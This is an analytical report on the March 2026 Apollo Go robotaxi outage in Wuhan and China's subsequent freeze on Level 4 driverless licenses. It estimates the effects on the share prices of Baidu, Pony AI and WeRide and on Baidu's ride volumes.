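# How China's 2026 Robotaxi License Freeze Affected Chinese Operators and Their Foreign Rivals

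## What happened in Wuhan, and what did the license freeze forbid?

On the evening of March 31, 2026, a breakdown stopped about 100 robotaxis in traffic in Wuhan, a large city in central China. A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with or without a staff member on board. All of the stopped cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. In April, China suspended new licenses for driverless vehicles. This freeze applied to Baidu's competitors too, and it ended city by city from July.

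It came at a hopeful moment for the industry. Hu Minghe, writing for the business news site Bamboo Works, cites a February 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, which described 2025 as the turning point at which robotaxis moved from pilots toward commercial service. Eight companies matter in what follows:

- Baidu, best known for its search engine, runs the largest robotaxi service in China, with 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025.
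- Pony AI is a Chinese self-driving company with shares in New York and Hong Kong and robotaxis in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.
- WeRide, its closest Chinese rival, has shares in the same two markets and also operates abroad.
- XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, had begun testing a robotaxi on public roads and planned trial operations for later in 2026.
- Caocao, the ride-hailing arm of the carmaker Geely, plans to deploy thousands of purpose-built robotaxis in 2027.
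- Momenta is a Chinese developer of self-driving technology that was new to robotaxi testing in Shenzhen.
- Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is a leading robotaxi operator in the United States.
- Tesla, the American electric carmaker, is Waymo's best-known challenger at home.

### The outage

Apollo Go started in 2021 and came to Wuhan in May 2022. At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, the city's traffic emergency line began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of the road. *Wuhan police rescue passengers stranded in robotaxis* (Liu and Chen, 2026) summarizes the notice police issued the next day. According to the notice, officers and Apollo Go staff got all the passengers out and nobody was hurt. The police attributed the stoppage to a system failure, pending further investigation.

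The notice gave no vehicle count. The usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic police officer in a video by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, as Reuters reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Later Chinese coverage put the number at 80 to 100. That would be only part of Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet, which a machine-written digest attached to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts at more than 1,000 cars, based on figures from late 2024.

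The officer in the video said that the car doors opened, but that some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and phoned the police instead. Local media reported that some passengers sat in their cars for nearly two hours. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system cut the call off, and it took more than 20 attempts to get through to customer service. It was partly luck that no one was injured, since Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos in which other cars had run into the back of stationary robotaxis.

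The most specific account of the "system failure" is in 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the technology channel of the Chinese news portal Phoenix that marked a hundred days since the outage. According to the article, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal-risk strategy", the fallback a self-driving car uses when it cannot safely continue. In this case, the fallback was to stop on the spot. Robotaxis keep a cloud link partly for remote assistance, in which control-center staff advise a vehicle that cannot decide what to do. If cars stop wherever they are when the link fails, one server-side fault can halt dozens that have nothing wrong with them.

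That explanation fits what happened that evening well, but it is unconfirmed. The article gives no source for it, and as of late July neither Baidu nor the government had published a cause.

Beijing probably reacted more to the number of cars that failed together than to the harm done. Four months earlier, on December 6, 2025, a Hello robotaxi had struck two people near a pedestrian crossing in Zhuzhou, Hunan province. According to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, one of them was trapped under the car until bystanders and police lifted it. Both victims went to hospital, yet the authorities suspended only Hello's service in that city. Nobody went to hospital in Wuhan, but the consequences were national. Hu writes that a hundred robotaxis stopped in traffic start to look like an infrastructure problem, whereas one faulty robotaxi is a product problem. Something similar had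 happened abroad at the end of 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's cars stalled in the streets.

### Level 4, and who licenses it

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which millions of new Chinese passenger cars have, the system assists but the human driver remains responsible. At Level 4, the vehicle handles all driving within a defined area and needs no human to take over. The freeze applied only to Level 4 licenses, so it did not affect ordinary cars with driver-assistance functions.

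Companies progress to a paid driverless service in stages. Xiamen's 2026 draft rules, 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*, define three of these stages. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025) gives the year Shanghai first reached each one.

| Stage | What the company may do on designated public roads | First permits in Shanghai |
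|---|---|---|
| Road test | Test the automated driving functions | 2018 |
| Demonstration application | Carry people or goods as a trial | 2019 |
| Demonstration operation | Carry people or goods as a transport business, still as a trial | 2023 |

Shanghai's road tests began on a 5.6-kilometer stretch. Removing the safety driver, the staff member who can take control of the car, is a further hurdle within these stages. Four companies cleared it in Shanghai in July 2024, when the city issued its first permits for driverless demonstration application. A draft revision of the city's rules, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, adds full commercial operation as a fourth stage. Names vary from city to city, so "license" in a headline can mean anything from permission to run trials without passengers to permission to charge fares in a car without a safety driver. Below, "road-test permit" means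 the lowest of these permissions, and "demonstration-operation license" means a later-stage permission to carry passengers, in some cases for fares or without a safety driver.

Cities grant these permits under a national rule that the central ministries set in 2021. Under its consultation draft, 工业和信息化部's *智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理规范（试行）（征求意见稿）*, the three ministries in charge of industry, public security and transport run a joint mechanism, while provincial and city departments write the detailed rules and organize the testing. Xiamen divides the work similarly. Its industry bureau coordinates and checks the vehicle's standing in the national register, its transport bureau oversees demonstration operation, and its traffic police issue temporary plates for test vehicles. If each additional car needs its own paperwork from the city, a halt to new paperwork can cap a fleet even where the company has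 operated for years.

The central government also has a more direct role, but over vehicle models rather than taxi services. In a law firm's commentary, *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2023) explain a pilot that four ministries launched in November 2023. The ministries select and approve mass-producible models with Level 3 or Level 4 functions, then allow them on roads in limited areas. The carmaker and the operator apply together. A safety officer must sit in the driver's seat, so the pilot alone does not allow companies to run cars with that seat empty.

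Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, went to the legislature for its first reading in late August. The draft sets conditions for using public roads and holds the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the car is driving itself. During the freeze, so robotaxis still ran on trial rules that ministries and cities administered between them. A suspension would need no new law, and perhaps no published document, because the ministries could simply tell the cities.

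### The April order and the freeze

The official response came on April 14, two weeks after the outage, at a joint meeting on road testing. The meeting included the industry ministry's first department for equipment industry, the public security ministry's traffic management bureau and the transport ministry's department for transport services (Internet Info Agency, 2026). The departments told local authorities to review their own programs in light of recent safety incidents, correct any problems, supervise testing more closely and improve emergency response. They also planned a system for evaluating the technology's maturity and safety at national, local and company level. *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (Wang and Woo, 2026) ties the meeting directly to Wuhan.

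That account does not mention suspending licenses, and neither does CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026), which comes from the official news agency Xinhua.

The freeze became public on April 29 through Bloomberg, whose report The Star carried as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter, who would not give their names because they had no authority to speak publicly. They described the same April meeting, adding that it had brought in officials from the cities with robotaxis or self-driving pilots, and said that China had since stopped issuing new Level 4 licenses. By their account the suspension kept companies from doing three things:

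- adding robotaxis to their existing fleets;
- starting a new test project;
- expanding to a new city.

The sources did not know how long it would last. Shares in Baidu, Pony AI and WeRide fell that day.

Cars that already had licenses could keep operating. Pony AI told Bloomberg that its services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen were running normally and that preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were on schedule. WeRide also reported normal service. Baidu's Wuhan cars, however, had been off the road since April 1 while local authorities investigated. The local stoppage and the national license freeze had the same origin but were separate measures, and only Baidu was affected by both.

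Reuters could not immediately verify the report of a freeze, and the three ministries did not answer questions from either agency. Four weeks later, on May 26, Pony AI's chief executive, James Peng, came close to denying it, telling Reuters that the safety review did not entail a suspension of licenses. He said that Pony AI had completed all its evaluations and that its business had not suffered. Two days later, Caixin Global (2026) described a "temporary regulatory tightening" and a brief pause, in an article mainly about how Pony AI, WeRide and others had added hundreds of driverless cars since the start of the year.

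Peng had an obvious interest in reassuring customers and shareholders. The statement may also be literally true without contradicting Bloomberg, if the review and the halt in licensing were separate instructions to the cities. The hundreds of cars added to fleets are harder to reconcile with a flat ban on enlarging them, even though some must have arrived between January and March, before any freeze, and a company could perhaps still deploy cars under permissions it already held.

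Bloomberg, however, published a second report in July, again citing unnamed people, on how the suspension had ended. WeRide, commenting for that story, welcomed a "clear, stable and predictable regulatory environment" and did not dispute that there had been a freeze. Most likely, China did stop issuing new licenses, but the freeze was looser or less uniform across cities than the three prohibitions suggest.

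No official notice of the freeze has come to light. Bloomberg and Reuters cite none, and the closest document, the ministries' April 14 statement, orders only a review. City governments may well have received an unpublished instruction. Without an official text, anyone measuring the freeze's effects has no official start date, scope or list of exceptions to work from.

### The earlier pause

Chinese regulators had done this before, and Baidu had been at the center of it then too. In the summer of 2024, as Baidu's Apollo Go expanded in Wuhan, many residents complained that its cars drove too timidly and caused jams, and locals turned the service's Chinese name into "silly radishes" (Fortune, 2024). The deeper worry was about jobs, because Apollo Go was undercutting the city's estimated 24,000 taxi drivers on price.

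According to Bloomberg, residents protested, and in late 2024 regulators froze approvals for several months to calm the public. Permits resumed in early 2025. Caixin Global (2025) describes a "policy cooling" during 2024 and a better climate by the end of that year, as Wuhan, Beijing and Guangzhou adopted new robotaxi rules. The two accounts are compatible if the rules came first and the permits followed some weeks later. Two approvals are consistent with this timing. WeRide announced on February 24, 2025 that its new model had begun fully driverless commercial service in Beijing with official approval (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Expands Its Unmanned Driving Fleet! Up to Five Passengers Per Ride*, 2025). On March 27, Pony AI received Shenzhen's first permit for a fully driverless commercial pilot (Gasgoo, *Pony.ai permitted to conduct driverless Robotaxi commercial operation in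 Shenzhen*, 2025).

In 2024 the regulators were responding to anger about jobs and fares, and in 2026 to a technical failure that had blocked roads. But the earlier pause gave companies and investors a precedent in April 2026. It had lasted months, and regulators never formally explained it, but approvals then resumed and the industry grew faster than before.

### The return of permits

The 2026 freeze followed roughly that course. The industry-wide review ended in late June, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, and some cities then gradually resumed issuing permits. Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen, and announced it on July 21, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026).

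Shenzhen restarted licensing after revising its rules to sort roads into tiers, lower the barriers to entry and explore opening the entire city to robotaxis. At least in that city, newcomers faced easier conditions after the freeze than before it.

Momenta's permit was for road testing, the lowest stage, so it is weak evidence of when cities resumed approving larger fleets or paid driverless service. Bloomberg named neither the other cities nor the other recipients. The length of the freeze is therefore approximate. Momenta announced its permit 14 weeks after the ministries' April 14 meeting and just under 12 weeks after Bloomberg's first report. A company waiting for a permit in a slower city, or for a later-stage license, may have waited longer.

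Apollo Go returned to Wuhan gradually. Residents filmed its cars, some with safety drivers, on the streets from early July, and by August 3 passengers could hail them again in three districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

### Timeline

- Late 2024: Regulators freeze robotaxi approvals for several months after protests in Wuhan.
- Early 2025: Permits resume.
- March 31, 2026: About 100 Apollo Go cars stop in traffic in Wuhan.
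- April 1: Apollo Go halts its service throughout the city.
- April 14: Three ministries order local self-reviews of road testing.
- April 29: Bloomberg reports the freeze on new Level 4 licenses.
- May 26: Pony AI's chief executive says the safety review involves no suspension of licenses.
- Late June: The industry-wide review ends.
- July: Some cities begin issuing permits again; Momenta announces its Shenzhen permit on July 21.
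- August 3: Phoenix reports Apollo Go back in service in three Wuhan districts.
- Late August: The national legislature takes up a draft road safety law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles.

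## How far did share prices fall, and how much was due to the freeze?

Baidu's shares closed 2.76% lower in Hong Kong on April 29, the day Bloomberg reported the license freeze. The Hong Kong market rose that day, so Baidu fell roughly 4 to 5% relative to it. Pony AI and WeRide, which do little besides self-driving, probably fell further. The freeze report very likely pushed all three down, but shares this volatile often move as much without such news. Baidu and Pony AI shareholders lost far more in 2026, but mostly on other days, some before the freeze and some after permits had returned.

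### The prices on April 29

The most widely repeated figure was a fall of 3.9%. In the Bloomberg story that The Star carried, Baidu was down "as much as 3.9%" in Hong Kong, while Pony AI and WeRide had each lost around 2%. "As much as" refers to the lowest price of the session so far, which may last only a minute. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) omitted that qualifier and reported a fall of 3.9%, with smaller declines for the rivals. Baidu recovered more than a quarter of that loss by the close, ending the day down 2.76%, according to The Standard's *Hang Seng Index closes above 26000 points Ping An jumps 6pc* (2026).

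The ranking of the three companies by size of fall also changed. *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan* (Alvarez, 2026) reports falls of 2.8% for Baidu, 5.5% for Pony AI and 4.7% for WeRide. It does not label these as closing figures, but Baidu's matches its fall at the close, so the other two are probably closing figures too. If so, the idea that investors punished Baidu most is based on early prices.

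All three companies also trade in New York. Malik (2026), in *BIDU Stock In For A Rough Ride*, reported prices from the overnight session, a period of thin trading before the American exchanges open, and Pony AI again fell furthest. During regular New York hours Baidu was down about 3%, according to Rallies' *Baidu drops as China pauses new Level 4 robotaxi permits* (2026). The Hong Kong and New York falls cannot be added together, because they are mostly the same loss recorded some hours apart. One American Baidu share represents eight ordinary shares, so the two prices track each other.

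| April 29, 2026 | Baidu | Pony AI | WeRide | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, early report | −3.9% (day's low) | about −2% | about −2% | The Star |
| New York shares, overnight | −2% | −5.7% | −2.8% | Malik |
| Hong Kong, later report | −2.8% | −5.5% | −4.7% | Alvarez |

None of these reports mentions a fall in XPeng or Caocao. Carmakers' shares generally rose that day. *Hong Kong Market Close* (價值研究社, 2026) lists Nio up nearly 9%, BYD up more than 4%, and Geely Automobile, from the group behind Caocao, up more than 5% in the afternoon. A day later, XPeng fell 2.40% in Hong Kong and then rose 2.77% in New York, according to *XPeng April deliveries rise sequentially on intelligent driving demand* (RTTNews, 2026). We can infer little about the freeze from two opposite moves within 24 hours, and XPeng earns its money from selling cars, which needed no Level 4 license.

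### Taking the market out of the price

A share can fall because of news about the company or because everything is falling. Economists separate the two with an event study, which estimates what the share would have done on an ordinary day with the same market and treats the rest as the effect of the news. That remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

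The analyst first fits a straight line to the share's daily returns plotted against the market's over a period before the event, often 100 or more trading days. The slope, β, is the share's usual sensitivity to the market. With a β of 1.5, a share typically gains 1.5% when the market gains 1%. The intercept, α, is the share's average daily return when the market is flat. The analyst then puts the market's return on the event day into the formula and subtracts the result from the share's actual return.

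Baidu's actual return on April 29 was −2.76%. The Hang Seng Index, Hong Kong's main benchmark, gained 1.68% and closed at 26,111 points, according to RTHK's *HK stocks close 1.68pc higher* (2026). Daily drift is normally a small fraction of a percent, so α can be set to zero. If β is 1, Baidu's abnormal return is −2.76 − 1.68 = −4.44%.

β is the uncertain part. Stock Alarm, a site for share traders, gave Baidu a β of 1.31 in the spring, while Google Finance's *Baidu Inc* showed 0.57 in late September. Providers use different periods and benchmarks, and both figures belong to the New York shares, so neither is an exact fit for Hong Kong. They do give a plausible range. Another approach is to drop the broad index, which insurers and property companies helped lift that day, and compare Baidu with other large Chinese internet companies. The Standard has Alibaba up 3.24%, Meituan up 3.55% and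 Tencent up 1.14%, an average of 2.64%.

| Comparison | Expected return | Baidu's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Hang Seng Index, β = 0.57 | +0.96% | −3.7% |
| Hang Seng Index, β = 1 | +1.68% | −4.4% |
| Hang Seng Index, β = 1.31 | +2.20% | −5.0% |
| Alibaba, Meituan and Tencent, β = 1 | +2.64% | −5.4% |

Baidu did worse than its closing price suggests in every version of the calculation. With a β of 1, the same calculation gives about −7.2% for Pony AI and −6.4% for WeRide, if Alvarez's figures are Hong Kong closes.

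The method attributes any price move that the market does not explain to the freeze, but there was other news on April 29. According to 價值研究社, Chinese chip shares fell after foreign media reported that the US Commerce Department had told several equipment makers to stop supplying certain tools to the chipmaker Hua Hong. Hua Hong closed down about 4.6%. Baidu has a chip subsidiary, Kunlunxin, so some of Baidu's fall may have been due to the chip news.

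A full-day return also mixes the reaction to the Bloomberg report with hours of earlier trading. Malik's article, which already cited the report, appeared at 2:36 p.m. Hong Kong time, less than an hour and a half before the main session ended. Minute-by-minute prices would better separate the reaction from the earlier trading.

### An unusual day, or an ordinary one?

An abnormal return is informative only when compared with the share's normal swings. AlphaQuery's *Baidu, Inc. (BIDU)* (2026) puts Baidu's annualized volatility at 0.4755 over the 180 days to April 20. Dividing that by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives a daily volatility of about 3.0%. The closing fall of 2.76% was therefore less than one standard deviation. If returns followed a bell curve, Baidu's shares would fall that far or further on about one trading day in six.

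The abnormal return of −4.4% was about 1.5 standard deviations, short of the two or so that researchers conventionally require before ruling out chance. This slightly understates how unusual the fall was, because the 3.0% volatility figure includes swings that came from the market, which should be removed first. If the market accounted for half the variance in Baidu's returns, for example, the remaining volatility would be 2.1% a day and the fall would be 2.1 standard deviations, just past the usual threshold. The 95% range for the effect would then run from almost nothing to a loss of nearly 9%.

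A shorter window makes the day's fall look more unusual. Baidu's volatility over the ten days to April 20 was 0.2614, or 1.6% a day (AlphaQuery), and a 4.4% abnormal fall is 2.7 times that. But ten days is too small a sample to support a firm conclusion. It can miss the bigger moves that a share makes every few weeks, and Baidu made several that spring. In New York it fell 5.6% on February 26, according to preliminary closing prices reported by Wallstreetcn (2026), and 3.3% on April 21.

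Pony AI and WeRide shares swing even more. On March 27, WeRide fell 9% in New York and Pony AI fell 5.7%, according to Wallstreetcn. Pony AI lost another 7% on March 30, the day before the outage, and gained 10.7% on April 8. The China index barely moved on March 30 and rose 3.1% on April 8, so most of each move was specific to Pony AI. Relative to the market, Pony AI's gain on April 8 was about as large as its loss on the day of the freeze report.

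No single company's share price gives strong evidence that the freeze had an effect, but the three together give more. Pony AI and WeRide shares often move in different directions. On March 30, for example, WeRide rose 2% while Pony AI fell 7%. On April 29 both fell, as did Baidu, even though most technology shares rose that day. A report that hurt exactly these three companies had just come out. Chance is a poor explanation for all three falling together, though it could account for much of the size of any one fall.

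### The outage and the two weeks after the meeting

If investors had blamed Baidu for the outage itself, its shares should have dropped four weeks earlier. The cars stopped in Wuhan shortly before 9 p.m. on March 31, about half an hour before trading began in New York, so most investors would have learned of it on April 1. Baidu's shares "edged slightly higher" that day, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes market news. The NASDAQ Golden Dragon China Index, which follows Chinese companies with American listings, rose 0.3%, based on figures in FRED's *NASDAQ Golden Dragon China Net Total Return Index (NASDAQHXCNTR)* (2026). MEXC is a weak source and gives no percentage, but if it is right, the abnormal return on the outage was close to zero.

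Malik notes that Baidu's shares hit an eight-month low at the end of March and had risen about 17% by the time the freeze was reported. They rose while Baidu's Wuhan fleet stood idle. Investors seem to have treated the breakdown as a technical mishap and to have worried only when it led to a national restriction.

Some investors may have known about the freeze earlier. City officials attended the ministries' April 14 meeting and then had to pass instructions on to companies, so word could have reached the market well before April 29. If investors who had heard sold shares, the price would have fallen beforehand, and the one-day figure would understate the freeze's effect.

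Share prices show no sign of a leak on April 14, the day of the meeting. Baidu gained 5.4% in New York that day and WeRide 4%, while the China index rose 2.4%, according to Wallstreetcn. Baidu's 3.3% loss on April 21 may or may not reflect a leak. The same is true of the short run of losses just before the report, when the shares were heading for a third straight decline, according to Malik.

Researchers usually account for leaks by adding up abnormal returns over the whole period in question, but that does not help much here because random movement grows with the square root of the number of days. Over the ten trading days between the meeting and the report, Baidu's ordinary volatility of 3.0% a day accumulates to about 9.5%, so a leak that lowered the price by 3 or 4% could not be distinguished from normal movement.

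### The cost of a delay

Estimating how much a licensing pause should reduce a company's value helps to judge whether the falls were reasonable. A company's shares are worth the cash it will earn in future, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. If a freeze only postpones that cash, the only loss comes from discounting it for the extra delay. At a discount rate of 12% a year, postponing every cash flow by three months multiplies the value by 1 / 1.12^0.25, or 0.972, which is a loss of 2.8%.

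| Delay to all cash flows | Loss of value at 12% | Loss of value at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| 6 months | 5.5% | 8.7% |
| 12 months | 10.7% | 16.7% |

The same calculation can estimate how long a delay investors expected. At a discount rate of 12%, Pony AI's abnormal return of −7.2% implies a delay of about eight months, and WeRide's −6.4% implies about seven. Investors may well demand a 20% return from young companies that lose money, and at that rate the implied delays are five months and a little over four. The falls were therefore about what one would expect if investors thought the earlier months-long pause was being repeated. The first new permits came about three months after the meeting, so investors were, if anything, slightly too pessimistic.

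The 2.8% figure treats the freeze as a pure delay, which is too high for a three-month pause because existing cars stayed on the road and kept earning fares. But engineers and offices cost money whether or not new cars arrive. Pony AI had an operating loss of $58.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to TTNews' *Pony AI Lifts 2026 Robotaxi Fleet Goal on Faster Growth* (2026), and each extra quarter before the business breaks even adds another loss of that kind. Investors on April 29 also had to consider that the freeze might end in permanently stricter rules, which would reduce future earnings and not just delay them.

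### Why did Baidu fall as much as it did?

Baidu is mainly an internet company, and Malik writes that robotaxis are still a small part of its operations. That would explain a smaller fall than Pony AI's, but 4.4% against the market is still a lot. Suppose, purely for illustration, that robotaxis made up a tenth of Baidu's value. If that tenth lost 7%, as Pony AI did, Baidu as a whole should have lost 0.7%. At that rate, robotaxis would have to make up about 60% of Baidu's value for the freeze alone to explain the entire 4.4%. One trader whom Malik quotes complained that the market gave Baidu's robotaxis no value, yet was ready to give them a negative one when something went wrong.

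Blame for the outage is the obvious explanation for the gap, although investors had known about the outage for four weeks and had apparently not been worried by it. The freeze report may have changed their view by showing how seriously Beijing took the outage. A regulator that halts a whole industry over one company's failure may well treat that company more harshly afterward.

The closure in Wuhan is a better candidate, since it affected only Baidu and some investors may have learned of it only from Bloomberg's report. But in the illustration above, the unexplained part of the fall is about 3.7% of Baidu's total value, or more than a third of the value of its robotaxi business. That is a lot to attribute to a temporary closure in one city, even one as important to Apollo Go as Wuhan.

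Baidu's other businesses soften the effect of robotaxi news on its shares, but they also expose the shares to unrelated news, such as that day's trouble in the chip industry. Rallies suggests that some traders were also reducing their holdings ahead of quarterly results due on May 18. Together with ordinary daily price swings of 2 or 3%, these factors could explain the fall without a large robotaxi effect. Most likely, the loss of new licenses explains perhaps a percentage point of Baidu's fall, and fears specific to Baidu, other news and chance explain the rest. For Pony AI and WeRide, the freeze probably explains most of the fall.

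The loss may also have been brief. Baidu's New York shares closed at $123.49 on April 21, and an undated Stock Alarm snapshot from before the May results shows a previous close of $126.53. If the snapshot dates from the days just after the freeze report, as seems probable, the shares had already recovered.

### Forecasts and price targets

Judging by their published ratings, analysts were not alarmed. Bloomberg's report on the freeze still cited an estimate by Soochow Securities, a Chinese broker, that the industry would be worth 83.1 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) by 2030. If the market were growing by, say, 50% a year in 2030, a three-month delay in its growth would lower that year's figure by almost 10%, to about 75 billion yuan. That difference is much smaller than the errors in four-year forecasts for a young industry, and an analyst who expected companies to catch up after the freeze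 would have no reason to change the estimate.

Two brokers rated WeRide a "buy" around the time of its first-quarter results on May 13, two weeks after the freeze became public. KrASIA's *WeRide posts record quarterly revenue as robotaxi rollout gains pace* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs began covering the company with a price target of HK$54.23, and that Huatai Securities repeated its earlier rating with a target of HK$50. Goldman's reasons included WeRide's early start in foreign markets, where the freeze did not apply, and the growth of its fleet, even though the freeze was supposed to prevent that growth in China.

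These ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Goldman had no earlier target for WeRide, so nobody can tell whether the freeze lowered the one it set. Huatai's repeated rating is more informative because Huatai could have downgraded but didn't, though brokers are generally slow to drop "buy" ratings.

The French broker BNP Paribas Exane began coverage of Baidu with an "outperform" rating and a target of $161, about 30% above the price on April 21. The rating appears in a list of headlines beside *Baidu robotaxis reportedly halted mid-traffic causing crashes in Wuhan, China* (Cheng, Kolodny and Chin, 2026), which suggests that it dates from around the time of the outage. If so, it is consistent with the calm market reaction on April 1 but doesn't reflect BNP's view of the freeze, which had not yet been reported.

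### After April

Pony AI's New York shares had already fallen around 30% in 2026, and WeRide's almost 10%, before the freeze became public. By May 26, Pony AI was down about 36% for the year. Its 5.5% fall on April 29 came after most of that loss, so it equals just under four percentage points of the price at the start of the year. Even if the freeze caused all of that day's fall and the shares never regained it, it accounts for only about a ninth of the loss by May 26.

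Pony AI's shares were up 3.6% at $9.24 by 10:15 a.m. in New York on May 26, according to TTNews, after the company reported quarterly revenue of $34.3 million against the $21.7 million that analysts had expected. It also raised its fleet target for the year. Its chief executive denied a license suspension the same day, so we can't tell how much of the rise was due to the results and how much to the denial. The rise was also small for Pony AI, and it was measured within the first hour of trading.

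If investors marked the shares down on April 29 because they expected a delay of five to eight months, and the delay turned out to be three, the return of permits in July should have reversed part of the loss. An event study needs a single date, but permits came back city by city, and press reports such as AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* followed later. With the news spread over weeks, a gain of a few percent would be even harder to detect than the loss in April.

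Baidu's shares did not recover over the summer. At the end of June, the German market commentary *Baidu* (2026) attributed weeks of decline partly to the long wait for Kunlunxin's stock-market listing, which Baidu had announced in January. During afternoon trading on August 18, *Baidu-Aktie -9%* (2026) reported that the shares were down 9%. By then, Chinese cities had been issuing permits again for weeks, and Apollo Go had been back in Wuhan for two weeks. On September 1, the first day of Baidu's dual-primary listing in Hong Kong, the shares closed down 2.6% at HK$93.70, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu’s Shares Slide in Hong Kong on Dual-Primary Listing Debut* (2026). That was almost the same loss as on the day of the freeze report.

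By September 24, Baidu's shares were trading at $88.08 in New York, 29% below their price on April 21 and close to their lowest point in a year. They had risen in the weeks after the outage, while the cars were off the road, and fallen in the months when permits and the Wuhan service were coming back. Because the price moved in the opposite direction from the regulatory news, robotaxi licensing cannot have been the main cause. The outage could still have contributed to the fall by slowly damaging Baidu's reputation, an effect that no one-day figure would capture.

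## What did the outage cost Baidu?

Apollo Go's fully driverless rides fell from 3.2 million in the first quarter of 2026 to about 1 million in the second, a drop of 69%. The lost fares were too small to matter much to Baidu as a whole. Losing Wuhan was more serious, because it was the city where Baidu had reported that its robotaxis covered their running costs. In mid-November Apollo Go was still testing cars there to prepare for a return to commercial service.

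Baidu's ride numbers fell because its cars came off the road. The license freeze alone would have kept ride numbers roughly level, since cars that already had licenses stayed in service.

### Before the outage

Apollo Go began fully driverless commercial service in Wuhan in August 2022, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Across the whole service, Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, a weekly peak above 350,000 in March and year-over-year growth of over 120% in total rides.

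Most of that growth had come during 2025. The 3.2 million rides were slightly fewer than the previous quarter's 3.4 million. Baidu (2026) reported a weekly peak of just over 300,000 for that earlier quarter. The Lunar New Year holiday in February probably explains the dip, since commuting stops and many residents leave the big cities, and the March peak suggests that demand had more than recovered. Projecting 120% growth through the rest of 2026 would still overstate Baidu's losses from the outage.

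The timing makes it unusually easy to compare Baidu's results before and after the outage. The cars stopped in Wuhan about three hours before the first quarter ended, and Apollo Go suspended its service there on April 1, the first day of the second quarter. The first-quarter figures therefore reflect almost none of the outage, while the second-quarter figures cover three full months without service in Wuhan.

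### How far did rides fall?

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, gave the second-quarter figure on an August 18 investor call transcribed by Stock Alarm. Baidu (2025) reported more than 2.2 million driverless rides for the second quarter of 2025, and China Daily reported 3.1 million for the third.

| Quarter of 2026 | Fully driverless rides | Same quarter of 2025 | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
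| First | 3.2 million | about 1.4 million (implied) | over +120% (total rides) |
| Second | about 1 million | over 2.2 million | about −55% |
| Third | no total reported | 3.1 million | unknown, probably negative |

For the third quarter, Baidu highlighted its growth in Shenzhen, where driverless rides rose about 170% from the second quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). If all of the second quarter's million rides had taken place in Shenzhen, that growth would have produced 2.7 million rides, which is roughly the most Apollo Go could have provided across all cities. The real total was lower unless another city grew even faster, and Wuhan, the likeliest candidate, had barely reopened. Apollo Go therefore almost certainly carried at least 13% fewer driverless passengers than in the third quarter of 2025.

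The true gap was probably wider. If Shenzhen supplied 30% of the second quarter's rides and rides in other cities stayed level, the third-quarter total would be about 1.5 million, half that of a year earlier.

Third-quarter rides can also be estimated from distance driven. Apollo Go's cars covered about 34 million kilometers that quarter, according to 杨's report. By the summer, the service had driven roughly 350 million kilometers and given 23 million rides in total, or about 15 kilometers per ride. At that ratio, 34 million kilometers would mean about 2.2 million rides. That may well be too high, because the ratio includes test drives and empty trips to pickup points, and Apollo Go was doing a lot of testing that autumn.

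The number of rides Apollo Go lost to the outage depends on how many it would have delivered otherwise. If the second quarter had matched the first, the loss would be 2.2 million rides. If rides had kept growing 120% a year, Apollo Go would have delivered about 4.8 million, making the loss 3.8 million. Repeating March's peak week for thirteen weeks gives a figure in between, but this assumes that every week would have matched the peak.

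The freeze could have contributed only to the part of the loss above 2.2 million. It kept Baidu from freely adding cars that might have provided more rides. But Baidu had a large idle fleet in Wuhan at the time, so a ban on new vehicles was hardly its main constraint.

### Wuhan and the other cities

Baidu does not publish rides by city, so Wuhan's share has to be estimated from the size of the drop in Baidu's total rides. If rides elsewhere had stayed level, Wuhan would have accounted for 2.2 million of the first quarter's 3.2 million rides, or 69%.

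They may not have stayed level, though. Li attributed the drop to "operational adjustments in certain domestic cities due to regulatory considerations", according to Stock Alarm's transcript. He said "cities", so Baidu also cut back in at least one city other than Wuhan, and some of the lost rides were in places that had no mass breakdown. But services that Baidu did not cut back may have grown, which would have hidden part of the loss in Wuhan.

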